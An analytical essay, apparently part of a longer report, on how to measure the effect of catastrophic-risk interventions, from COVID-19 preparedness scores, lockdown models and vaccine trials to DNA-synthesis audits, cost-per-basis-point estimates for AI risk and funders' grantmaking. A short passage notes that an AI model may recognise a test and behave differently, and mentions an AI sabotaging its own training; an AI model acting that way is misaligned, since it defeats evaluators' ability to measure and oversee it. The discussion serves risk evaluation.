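*The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, though the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published attempts to test the index concluded that it had failed.

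Part of the problem was that countries with good laboratories find more of their COVID-19 deaths and also score higher on the index. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa recorded about 9%. Suppose a rich country has 1,000 deaths per million and a poor one has 2,000. At those rates they would report 750 and 180, so the rich country's death rate would look about four times as high when it was actually half as high. Rich countries also have older populations, and about 80% of the people COVID-19 killed were 60 or over.

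When Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for under-reporting, age and national income, the relationship reversed. A 10% higher score (55 instead of 50, for example) was associated with 15.7% fewer deaths in the first 100 days and 10.3% fewer in the first 300, although the uncertainty interval for the second figure just reaches zero. The result has some weaknesses. The adjusted death totals come from a model, and the main analysis uses the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic. One of the researchers also works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

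The relationship between preparedness scores and death rates also depended on when it was measured. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) reports that across the larger EU countries and the UK, the correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Depending on which of these dates they chose, an evaluator could have reported that preparedness was harmful, useless or helpful.

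The most recent of these studies is less favourable to the index. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. This measure doesn't depend on anyone diagnosing COVID-19. Across 59 countries, those with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years wasn't statistically significant. They concluded that the index mainly reflects a country's general level of development. However, splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, so preparedness may still have helped.

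Better-prepared countries probably did somewhat better, but it isn't clear that what the index counted was the reason. The index mostly scored capacities, such as laboratories, plans and laws, and a government can have all of these and still act too late. Britain ranked second, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the response of its four governments as "too little, too late". It says the widespread belief that the country was well prepared contributed to their failure to see the urgency.

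A checklist for AI companies could go wrong in the same way. A company might get full marks for having a response team and a written plan for a stolen or misbehaving model, then take three days to notice the theft or misbehavior. A regulator could learn more from an unannounced drill that measures how many hours the company needs to find the model and shut it down. A fast response would be evidence only about the kind of emergency the drill simulated.

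### How many lives did lockdowns save?

Once European governments had acted, researchers tried to estimate the effect. The best-known attempt is by Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. The team, based mainly at Imperial College London, studied 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. Its model is built around the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. New infections on day t are

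iₜ = Rₜ × Σ iₛ gₜ₋ₛ

where iₛ is the number of infections on an earlier day s and g gives the share of transmission that happens after each possible delay. A fixed share of infected people die some weeks later. The researchers worked backwards from recorded deaths to find the values of R that fitted best.

To estimate each policy's effect from this, the researchers assumed that R changed only on days when a government introduced a new measure, and that each measure had the same relative effect in every country, except that the effect of the last measure introduced in each country could be specific to that country. They estimated that lockdowns reduced R by 81%. The effects of the other measures were too entangled to separate.

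The team then simulated a Europe in which R had stayed at its starting value, about 3.8 on average, and estimated that 3.1 million more people would have died. *The coronavirus response* reports that the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

Flaxman and colleagues called the simulation "illustrative only" because people would have become more careful without any government order. For example, if 1,000 people are infected and R stays at 3.8, about 792,000 people will be infected in the fifth round, but only 32,000 will be if frightened people stay at home and R falls to 2. The researchers also mentioned an error in the other direction, since more patients would have died in overwhelmed hospitals.

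More specifically, critics objected that the model tended to credit whichever measure came last. Sweden never had a lockdown, and its last measure was a ban on public events. Critics who ran the original code found that the model credited event bans with a 71% reduction in R in Sweden but less than 2% in the other ten countries. When they changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, most of the credit moved to that one. They didn't dispute that the measures had slowed the virus. But governments had introduced them within a few weeks of each other, and deaths follow infections after a long and variable delay, so the data couldn't show how much each measure had contributed.

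*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) makes a related point that doesn't depend on the model. A lockdown is a last resort, so governments impose one only while cases or deaths are still rising, and every wave eventually falls. Even if lockdowns did nothing, we would therefore see deaths rise before a lockdown and fall after it, however many countries we looked at.

That December, some of the Imperial team defended their conclusion in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020). They first estimated R day by day without using the dates when the measures began, then checked how well the measures, and data on people's movements, explained the changes in R. Lockdown still had the largest effect, and movement alone explained the changes much less well. This partly answers the complaint about allowing R to change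 only on certain days, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing, because the measures still came close together. The paper's final claim, that lockdown and the other measures together controlled the first wave, is more cautious and easier to defend.

*Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) replaced the sudden steps in the Flaxman model with a smooth curve. Fatal infections in the UK then appeared to be falling before the lockdown began on 24 March 2020. In Sweden they started to fall only a day or two later than in the UK. Other statisticians replied that daily deaths alone can't date the decline so precisely, and that a smooth curve may blur a sudden change. However, a random-sample survey in England asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started, and their answers also suggested an early peak.

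All of this is consistent with lockdowns having helped. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* accepts that they probably made waves end sooner, and a measure can save many lives even if it did not cause infections to start falling.

Forecasts of what would happen without a lockdown can be tested only when a government decides against one. The same paper gives two cases. Imperial College had predicted about 35,000 deaths in Sweden's first wave under social distancing without a full lockdown, but there were fewer than 6,000. In December 2021, the British government declined to order another lockdown against the omicron variant, and far fewer people in England were in hospital than in the projections advisers had relied on. Two cases are a small sample, but both forecasts were too high, an error that would make lockdowns look more valuable than they were.

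Official estimates still depend on such models. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that this number came from the Imperial team of Neil Ferguson, who also worked on the 3.1 million estimate, so the two figures aren't independent evidence. If Wood is right that infections were already falling by 24 March, the benefit of an earlier lockdown would probably have been smaller than estimated.

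### Why vaccine estimates start from firmer ground

Pfizer and BioNTech randomly assigned about 44,000 people to their COVID-19 vaccine or a placebo. In the main analysis, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine reduced the risk by about 95%. Both groups lived through the same epidemic under the same restrictions, so changes in public behaviour can't explain the difference. Nobody could run a comparable trial of national lockdowns.

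However, the trial had far too few deaths to measure lives saved. Over about six months, COVID-19 killed one person in the vaccine group and two in the placebo group. To estimate deaths prevented, researchers had to add other studies and a model of what would have happened to unvaccinated people.

Estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented differ widely. A team led by Oliver Watson at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that the vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, or 19.8 million counting unreported deaths. In 2025, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues estimated that the vaccines had prevented about 2.5 million deaths through the end of 2024. The second estimate is about an eighth to a sixth as large, even though it covers a much longer period.

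Most of the gap comes from the counterfactual. In the simplest case,

deaths prevented = people vaccinated × risk of death without the vaccine × share of that risk removed

Suppose a million people get a vaccine that removes 90% of their risk of death. If 0.5% of them would otherwise have died, the vaccine saves 4,500 lives. If 0.1% would have died, it saves 900. Lowering the effectiveness from 90% to 75% changes the estimate much less. The full models also have to estimate how much vaccination protected other people by slowing the spread.

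A good trial can show that a measure works and roughly what share of the risk it removes, but still leave the absolute reduction uncertain by a factor of several. The uncertainty would be far greater for an AI safeguard, because nobody knows the underlying risk nearly as well.

### Weapons destroyed and test orders refused

Biological attacks are too rare for programmes against them to count lives saved, so these programmes count other things. The oldest large example is the US Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which began in 1991, when Congress set out to help the former Soviet states secure and destroy their nuclear weapons. Its scorecard eventually listed more than 7,600 deactivated nuclear warheads and about 900 destroyed intercontinental missiles. The programme also helped to dismantle a factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, that the Soviet Union had built to produce anthrax.

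These counts are good evidence that particular dangers no longer exist, but they don't measure how much the risk fell, because a warhead in a well-guarded bunker counts the same as one behind a broken fence. Suppose the chance of a theft each year is 2% at one site and 0.01% at another. Emptying the first prevents 200 times as many thefts on average, even if the second holds ten times as many weapons. Russia might also have retired many of the missiles anyway under arms control treaties.

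Counting the material removed or destroyed works less well for pathogens than for uranium. Enriched uranium is difficult to make, so every kilogram removed leaves less to steal. A laboratory can regrow a pathogen from a tiny sample, so destroying 99 vials out of 100 may achieve very little. The biological part of the programme has therefore spent much of its money on safer laboratories and disease surveillance. The Global Health Security Index scores the same kinds of capacity, and their effect on risk is just as hard to estimate here.

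Audits of DNA synthesis companies come closer to measuring performance. Many companies make DNA to order, and some check both the customer and the requested sequence for signs of danger. An auditor can place test orders to find out what a company will ship, which its written policies alone would not reveal. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the fragments.

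A pass rate still doesn't measure risk reduction, because a real attacker can try more than one supplier. Suppose nine companies out of ten refuse every dangerous order and the tenth refuses none. An attacker who places one order with a random company fails 90% of the time, but one who keeps trying will eventually succeed unless a refusal leads to an investigation. If each refusal has a 10% chance of leading to one, the attacker succeeds about 65% of the time. If the chance is 50%, the attacker succeeds about 20% of the time. Whether companies report the orders they refuse may therefore matter as much as how many companies screen, and a test that records only whether the DNA arrived doesn't measure reporting.

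Screening is also only one step among many. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should study the whole chain from an attacker's intention to the release of a pathogen, including materials, skills and laboratory access. Its judgement that AI models posed no immediate risk predates today's far more capable models, but the argument for studying the whole chain still holds. If 95% of would-be attackers would fail at a later step anyway, even perfect screening prevents only about one attack for every 20 people it stops.

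### The 1% in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation

Funders often want a cost per unit of benefit despite these gaps. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie produced an influential one in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). Their formula for the cost of saving a year of life is

C / (N × L × R)

where C is the amount spent, N is the expected number of such disasters in a century, L is the number of life-years each would destroy, and R is the share of the risk that the spending removes.

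"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" estimates the cost of each life-year saved by reducing the risk of human extinction from a pandemic. It assumes that spending $250 billion would reduce that risk by 1% of its current level. It also assumes that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ life-years, roughly a population of 10 billion surviving for another million years, because it would prevent all future generations. One of its risk estimates comes from an informal 2008 survey of experts, whose median answer gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. With that estimate, the cost is about 13 cents per life-year. The paper's other risk estimates are hundreds or thousands of times lower and raise the cost to as much as about $1,600.

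R, the effect of the intervention, is an assumption. No study had found that spending $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk. The table keeps N at 2% and varies R. The last column counts only people alive today, assuming 8 billion people with an average of 40 years left to live.

| Share of the risk removed (R) | Absolute reduction | Cost per life-year, all generations | Cost per life-year, people alive today |
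|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 basis points | 1 cent | $390 |
| 1% | 2 basis points | 13 cents | $3,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 basis points | $12.50 | $390,000 |

The spending looks cheap in every row to someone who counts all future generations, but someone who counts only the living would need to know R before deciding, and the calculation can't provide it. The table also leaves out the possibility that R is negative, which could happen if the research paid for by the $250 billion made dangerous knowledge easier to find. A huge L would then make the expected harm huge as well.

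The comparison between threats is more robust. If the same spending removes the same share of the risk from extinction-level pandemics and from smaller attacks, C and R cancel out and the ranking depends only on N × L. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that work on extinction risks could be more cost-effective even with low estimates of their probability. That conclusion would fail if extinction risks were much harder to reduce. For example, if $250 billion removed 10% of the risk from smaller attacks but only 0.001% of the risk of extinction, the advantage of working on extinction risks would shrink by a factor of 10,000.

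### Misuse by people and AI that acts on its own

Much of this experience applies directly to AI misuse. Auditors could send dangerous requests to AI companies from ordinary accounts, as the MIT researchers did with DNA orders, and record how many get a useful answer and how many lead the company to investigate the account. Publishing results for each company would matter more than publishing an average, because attackers can choose the company with the weakest safeguards. These audits would complement laboratory uplift trials, which measure how much help a model gives but not how reliably companies withhold it.

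The lockdown dispute shows the difficulty of judging measures introduced at nearly the same time. After a serious incident, a company may add a stricter filter, identity checks and closer monitoring within two weeks. If misuse then falls, nobody can tell which measure was responsible, and the last one may get the credit. The company could avoid this by introducing each measure to randomly chosen groups of accounts a few weeks apart. That would leave some accounts with weaker protection for a while, so it suits additional safeguards better than a filter against mass-casualty weapons.

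Advanced AI chips are like uranium in that they are scarce, physical and hard to make, so counting them gives some indication of who can train a powerful model. A model's weights are more like a pathogen, because once someone has published or stolen a copy, securing the others does little to prevent misuse.

These methods are less reliable when the danger is an AI system acting on its own. A DNA company can't easily tell a test order from a real one, but a model may recognise a test. The people in the Pfizer trial were also reasonably similar to those who later got the vaccine, whereas an AI company's next model may differ greatly from the one it tested.

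Physical checkpoints are a partial exception. An AI system trying to make a pathogen would still need someone to supply the DNA, and a supplier that refuses dangerous orders would refuse them whether a person or an AI system placed them. An audit of that supplier is therefore evidence about the risk from both people and AI systems, but only for attacks that depend on ordering DNA.

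## How funders can act when impact cannot be verified

Funders have to decide which projects to support even when they can't verify what past projects achieved. To help, several researchers have estimated how much it costs to lower catastrophic AI risk by one basis point. Their figures differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, and each depends on a guess about how well the spending works.

### What a basis point costs

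In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere (2026) published an estimate he had made a few years earlier of how much the whole AI safety community had cost per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of existential risk reduction. He guessed that the community had lowered the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, that it had 300 to 10,000 members, and that each had cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. Dividing the cost by the reduction gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. For example, 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years cost $1 billion. If they lowered the risk by 20 basis points, each basis point cost $50 million.

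*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a smaller unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or a hundredth of a basis point. In one model, it assumes that 350 people are already lowering the risk by 10 percentage points, so each averts 286 microdooms on average. In another, it assumes that expanding the field to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 points, so each new person would avert about 10 microdooms. If a career costs $1 million, the cost per basis point is about $350,000 in the first model and $10 million in the second. Both models get the average per person by dividing an assumed total risk reduction by the number of people.

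In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose a package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They also expect it to lower the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Using a low official value for American lives and a high discount rate, they value that reduction at $646 billion. At that value, the package would cover its cost even if it lowered the risk by only 0.062 percentage points.

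Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point estimate by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own. They judge that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. The estimate may well be right, but it rests on judgement. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail, and they don't say how much of the reduction would come from the AI measures.

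Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade, at most half of which spending can remove. He also assumes that spending a full year of American GDP, roughly $30 trillion, would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With these inputs, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When he varied the inputs at random, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was too low or too hard to reduce.

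The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the other numbers in Jones's March 2025 draft. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about 1.6 years' GDP and lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points. Jones values removing a whole point at about 1.2 years' GDP, so this reduction is worth only about 0.4 years' GDP. The model seems to measure costs in decades of GDP and benefits in single years. If both were in the same unit, even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend would be zero unless a year's GDP could remove more than about 80% of the removable risk. This doesn't settle whether to spend the first billion dollars, which could achieve far more per dollar than a $30 trillion programme.

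In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner compare risky AI with a world in which spending removes the risk completely. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even if the risk is very low, and call the present underinvestment "colossal". Their figure is the most that society should pay for complete safety, and it doesn't show that spending this much would achieve it.

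Sempere also collects other people's figures. The forecaster Linch Zhang suggested paying $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, based on a gut feeling about available grants. Open Philanthropy once used a figure equivalent to $20 billion per basis point.

| Source | Cost per basis point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, AI safety community | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | A guess at the community's total effect |
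| *Microdooms*, linear model | About $10 million | An assumed effect of expanding the field |
| Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | Gut feeling |
| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | A threshold for beating global health grants |
| Shulman and Thornley | Up to $40 billion | An assumed effect of the whole package |
| Jones | About $1.2 trillion | An assumed effect of a year's GDP |

Some of these figures are estimates of what a reduction in risk costs, while others are the most someone would pay for it. Sempere thinks confusing the two has inflated the apparent value of many projects. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy an excellent pair for under $500. A funder choosing between AI projects needs to find the cheapest reduction available, however valuable the reduction is.

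The value of a reduction in risk matters more when funders compare AI safety with other causes. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected that Jones values a life at $10 million, while the best global health charities save one for about $5,000. Lowering the risk of human extinction by one basis point saves, in expectation, 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. Saving that many people through those charities would cost $4 billion, so AI safety work is the better way to save people now alive if it costs less than $4 billion per basis point. Sempere's whole range is below that, but nobody has shown that it is right.

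The choice of average can also change the estimated cost. In Sempere's simulation, the median cost is $27 million per basis point, while the mean is about $94 billion, because in some runs the researchers achieved almost nothing for their money. A donor with a fixed budget should average the reduction per dollar instead. In the simulation, $1 million removes 0.136 basis points on average, or about $7 million per basis point. That average leaves out the possibility that the community has increased the risk, which Sempere takes seriously because people from related circles helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

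### Why the best-looking grant is probably worse than it looks

A funder who picks the project with the highest estimated impact tends to pick one whose estimate has a large upward error, even if the estimates are unbiased overall. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. For example, if ten projects would each lower the risk by 1 basis point, and the funder's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 basis point, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 basis points on average, although that project is no better than the rest. With 100 such projects, the highest will average about 3.5.

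The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, which is what the funder would expect of a similar project before seeing the estimate. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, then

adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the estimate's variance. Suppose an applicant's estimate is 10 basis points with a standard deviation of 10, while the funder's prior is 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Then w = 4 / (4 + 100), or about 0.04, and the adjusted estimate is 1.35. If the applicant had much better evidence, with a standard deviation of only 2, the adjusted estimate would be 5.5.

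Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this kind of adjustment in 2011 (a commenter on *Microdooms* quotes him). He thought that most people who tried to be conservative still didn't lower their estimates enough, and that the harder GiveWell looked at an estimate, "the more unwarranted optimism" it found. Estimates for AI safety should usually shrink more than GiveWell's, because GiveWell studies health charities, for which there are trials and death rates.

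The prior for an AI safety project is a judgement too. A funder who thinks many projects do harm should use a prior mean near or below zero. Shrinkage also doesn't correct a bias that affects every estimate. If all applicants ignore the effect of their work on the race between AI companies, all their estimates may be too high even after shrinkage.

### The reduction needed to break even

A funder can also ask how large the effect would have to be. Suppose a project costs $50 million and a catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion. The project breaks even if it lowers the probability by

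$50 million / $10 trillion = 0.000005, or 0.0005 percentage points

That is a twentieth of a basis point. The US government's standard guidance on regulatory analysis has long recommended such calculations when agencies can't quantify an important benefit.

The threshold is low because the loss is large. If the funder values the loss at $1,000 trillion instead, the threshold falls a hundredfold, whether or not the project works. Even a serious project can easily have no effect, for instance if no developer ever uses its results, though people often assume that any serious effort must achieve a reduction as small as 0.0005 percentage points.

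Counting possible harm can move a project from above the threshold to below it. Suppose the project has a 7% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a 3% chance of raising it by the same amount, and otherwise no effect. The possible benefit alone gives an expected reduction of 0.0007 percentage points, which is above the threshold. Subtracting 0.0003 for the possible harm leaves 0.0004, which is below it.

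Break-even analysis is most useful for rejecting expensive proposals. On the same assumptions, a $50 billion programme would need to reduce risk by half a percentage point, and its backers should be able to explain how it would do so. Passing the test isn't enough to justify a grant, because another project might reduce risk more for the same money.

### Backing a few large successes

A funder may accept that most of its grants will fail if a few have very large successes. Karnofsky called this "hits-based giving" in a 2016 essay and cited the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. In a December 2025 newsletter, Jeremy Klemin of Coefficient Giving listed hits-based giving among the concepts essential to the organization's grantmaking, along with "worldview diversification", which means dividing money between different views of what matters most.

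This approach makes sense if a few projects are far better than the rest, but the shrinkage formula above can then shrink estimates too much. Suppose 99 projects in 100 would reduce risk by 1 basis point and the other would reduce it by 10. If an applicant estimates 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the project is almost certainly the exceptional one, and the funder should expect about 10, not 5.5. If the standard deviation is 10, the chance that the project is exceptional rises only from 1% to about 1.5%. Funders looking for exceptional projects therefore need good evidence even more than other funders do.

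The main objection to betting on rare hits is that failures no longer count against the funder. If each grant has a one in ten chance of being a hit, the chance of twenty failures in a row is 12%, and it takes 44 before the chance falls below 1%. The Rockefeller Foundation could eventually point to larger harvests as evidence of its success, but AI safety funders can point only to famous papers or influential organisations, not to measured reductions in risk. Some of their most famous successes may even have increased the risk. A funder using this strategy should write down in advance what would count as a hit.

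### Spreading money across worldviews

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that AI safety grants do 100 times as much good as health grants, and a 40% chance that they do no good. A funder who maximises expected good would spend everything on AI safety. A funder who diversifies would give something to both, and would do more good than the first funder if the AI safety work turned out to be useless.

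A funder loses little by diversifying if the best AI projects run out as spending rises. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (MichaelDickens, 2026) suggests that the value of an extra dollar may be inversely proportional to the total already invested. On that assumption, tripling a field's budget cuts the value of the next dollar to a third, and a smaller neglected area may then be the better choice. Choosing the shares is difficult because even an equal split depends on how the funder defines the categories. Splitting the money equally between "AI" and "health" gives AI half, but splitting it equally among "misuse", "loss of control" and "health" gives AI two-thirds.

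Estimates can at least make the underlying views explicit. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) started a discussion in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve under a stated set of assumptions. One estimate might assume that dangerous AI arrives within three years and another that it takes twenty, so donors could use whichever they find more plausible. Giving separate estimates is more honest than giving a single figure, because averaging such different views hides why people disagree.

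### Preferring measures with other benefits

Some measures are worth paying for even if they never prevent a global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley justify their pandemic measures this way. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so that reduction would prevent a fifth of them. Shulman and Thornley expect their measures to prevent more than a fifth and to cost less than $32 billion a year.

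The same reasoning could support better defences against cyberattacks, which happen every day. If ordinary benefits cover $45 million of a project's $50 million cost, the reduction in catastrophic risk has to justify only the remaining $5 million, and the break-even reduction falls from 0.0005 to 0.00005 percentage points. The funder can also measure the ordinary benefits, which will show whether the project works at all.

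But if a measure helps people even if it doesn't reduce catastrophic risk, they have more reason to pay for it themselves, so a donor's money is less likely to make a difference. Preferring such measures can also pull money away from unusual dangers. Companies and hospitals will pay for protection against ransomware, while hardly anyone profits from studying whether a future AI might sabotage its own training. A commercial benefit may also come with a harm, as critics say of training with human feedback.

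### Paying for information

Sometimes the best first grant is for a study. Suppose a funder has enough money for one of two programmes. The first has a 50% chance of removing 4 basis points of risk and otherwise does nothing, while the second certainly removes 1.5. The first is the better choice because its expected reduction is 2. If the funder could find out beforehand whether the first programme works, they would choose it half the time and the second the other half, for an average reduction of 2.75. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.75 basis points.

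Real studies are imperfect. If the study is right 80% of the time, the average is 2.35 basis points, so the study is worth 0.35 basis points before its cost. If it uses 10% of the budget and the programmes shrink in proportion, the average is about 2.1, and the study is still worthwhile. If it uses 20%, the average falls to about 1.9, and the funder should skip it. A study is worth nothing if the funder would choose the same programme whatever it found.

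A randomised trial of a model with and without its safeguards would be a good study to fund, since companies spend heavily on safeguards. It would probably change more decisions than a larger survey of how worried experts are.

The strongest reason not to wait for better evidence is that it may soon be out of date. In the discussion Trazzi started, Claire Zabel, then working on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that one study GiveWell relied on took eight years to publish, while approaches to AI safety can go in and out of fashion within a few years. Funders who expect dangerous AI soon should therefore prefer studies that take months, and fund them alongside the main programme where possible.

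### Paying for past impact

Under retroactive funding, a funder promises to pay for good results after they happen. Investors cover the initial costs in the hope of a later payment. An impact certificate gives its holder the right to that payment, and the holder can sell the certificate to someone else. Paul Christiano and the AI researcher Katja Grace tried a small version in 2015 by buying certificates for work that people had already done.

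A finished project is easier to judge than a proposal, and investors with good judgement have a reason to support unknown applicants. But a funder who sees that a developer has adopted a new test, for example, still has to estimate how much using the test lowers the risk. The funder must also decide how to divide the credit among contributors, perhaps by Shapley value.

A more serious problem is that nobody has to pay when a project does harm. Suppose a project is equally likely to lower catastrophic risk by 10 basis points or raise it by 20, so that on average it raises risk by 5. If a funder pays $1 million for each basis point removed and charges nothing for harm, the expected payment is $5 million, and an investor can profit from a project that is expected to increase risk. The funder could refuse to pay for any project that looked too risky at the start, even if it turned out well. This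 helps only if investors believe the funder will still refuse after a celebrated success.

Retroactive payments are therefore better suited to work that is unlikely to do much harm, such as finding errors in safety tests or reproducing published experiments. They are a poor way to fund work that might speed up AI development or reveal how to misuse AI.

### Are we clueless about long-run effects?

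The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises a deeper doubt in *Cluelessness* (2016), which distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an act's distant consequences. In the first, which Greaves calls simple cluelessness, the effects could be enormous, but we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones, so it seems reasonable to ignore them. For example, helping someone cross the road might change when they meet a future partner, and so which people ever exist.

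A funder faces complex cluelessness when it has specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no clear way to weigh them. Many AI safety grants fit this description. Paying for tests of dangerous capabilities might persuade governments to act, or it might show rival states which capabilities to pursue. A funder can't assume these effects cancel out.

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this problem is worse than most altruists admit, partly because we haven't even thought of many of the possible consequences. On this view, a single probability for each outcome would be arbitrary, so we should use a range. Suppose the reasonable probabilities put a grant's total effect anywhere from 3 units of harm to 5 units of good. If one option is better than another only when it does more good across the whole range, then making the grant is neither better nor worse than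 refusing it. DiGiovanni thinks most attempts to improve the far future are like this.

One reply is that funders have to choose anyway, and even a rough best guess is better than none. Forecasters who have to bet on an unfamiliar question can often do better than chance. DiGiovanni would answer that forecasters learn from questions that get resolved, and nobody gets feedback on predictions about the next million years.

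Others reply that extinction is permanent, so the effect of preventing it doesn't fade over time. This answers the worry that long-run effects fade, but it doesn't show that those effects are good. Someone who is clueless about the value of the far future would still be clueless about the value of ensuring that it happens.

A funder can also set aside the effects they are clueless about and act on the rest. DiGiovanni and several colleagues have explored a version of this idea, which they call "bracketing". It fits Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention, which depends only on the interests of people alive today. Their case is the most convincing reply for governments, since an AI catastrophe that killed billions of people would be terrible whatever happened in the distant future. But it doesn't establish whether a particular grant makes that catastrophe less likely. Funders are less uncertain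 about the next ten years than about the next million, and they can reduce this near-term uncertainty by studying what developers and governments do.

### What large funders say they do

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has responded to uncertainty by spending more and deciding faster. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation.

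Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because organisations need time to grow before a possible wave of new donations. One of its teams plans for short timelines, while others hedge across different dates. It also says that its spending is only a proxy for the good opportunities it finds, and that it still rejects many good proposals. The announcement includes no estimate of how much risk the grants remove. If extra money loses value as quickly as MichaelDickens suggests, a dollar at the new level of spending achieves about a third as much as one did in 2025. Moving quickly may still be right if dangerous AI is close, but it leaves less time to notice a bad grant before it is made.

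Coefficient Giving practices worldview diversification on a large scale by also supporting very different causes. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes the funder's support for global health, where results are much easier to measure.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, distributes money through a simulation. Several advisers each estimate how valuable the next dollar would be for each applicant, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. The donors decide how much weight to give each adviser, and an algorithm then goes through the advisers in turn, allocating small sums to each one's best remaining option. This tends to favour projects that at least one adviser strongly supports over those that everyone mildly likes. It is a sensible way to find unusual projects,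 but a project can get funded because one adviser greatly overestimates it, so the optimizer's curse is a particular concern.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment in October 2025, to be divided between health and "AI resilience". It describes the AI resilience programme as support for practical technical solutions that maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. Much of its recent giving has other aims. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 local non-profits. These may be excellent grants, but totals of spending on catastrophic AI risk should exclude them.

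Governments usually pay for defined research projects. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with partners from several countries and an initial £15 million, offering up to £1 million per project. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in safety research grants from the US National Science Foundation. These programmes formally review proposals and must account publicly for their spending, so they could publish evaluations more easily than private donors can. They are also slower and tend to favour research that academics already know how to judge.

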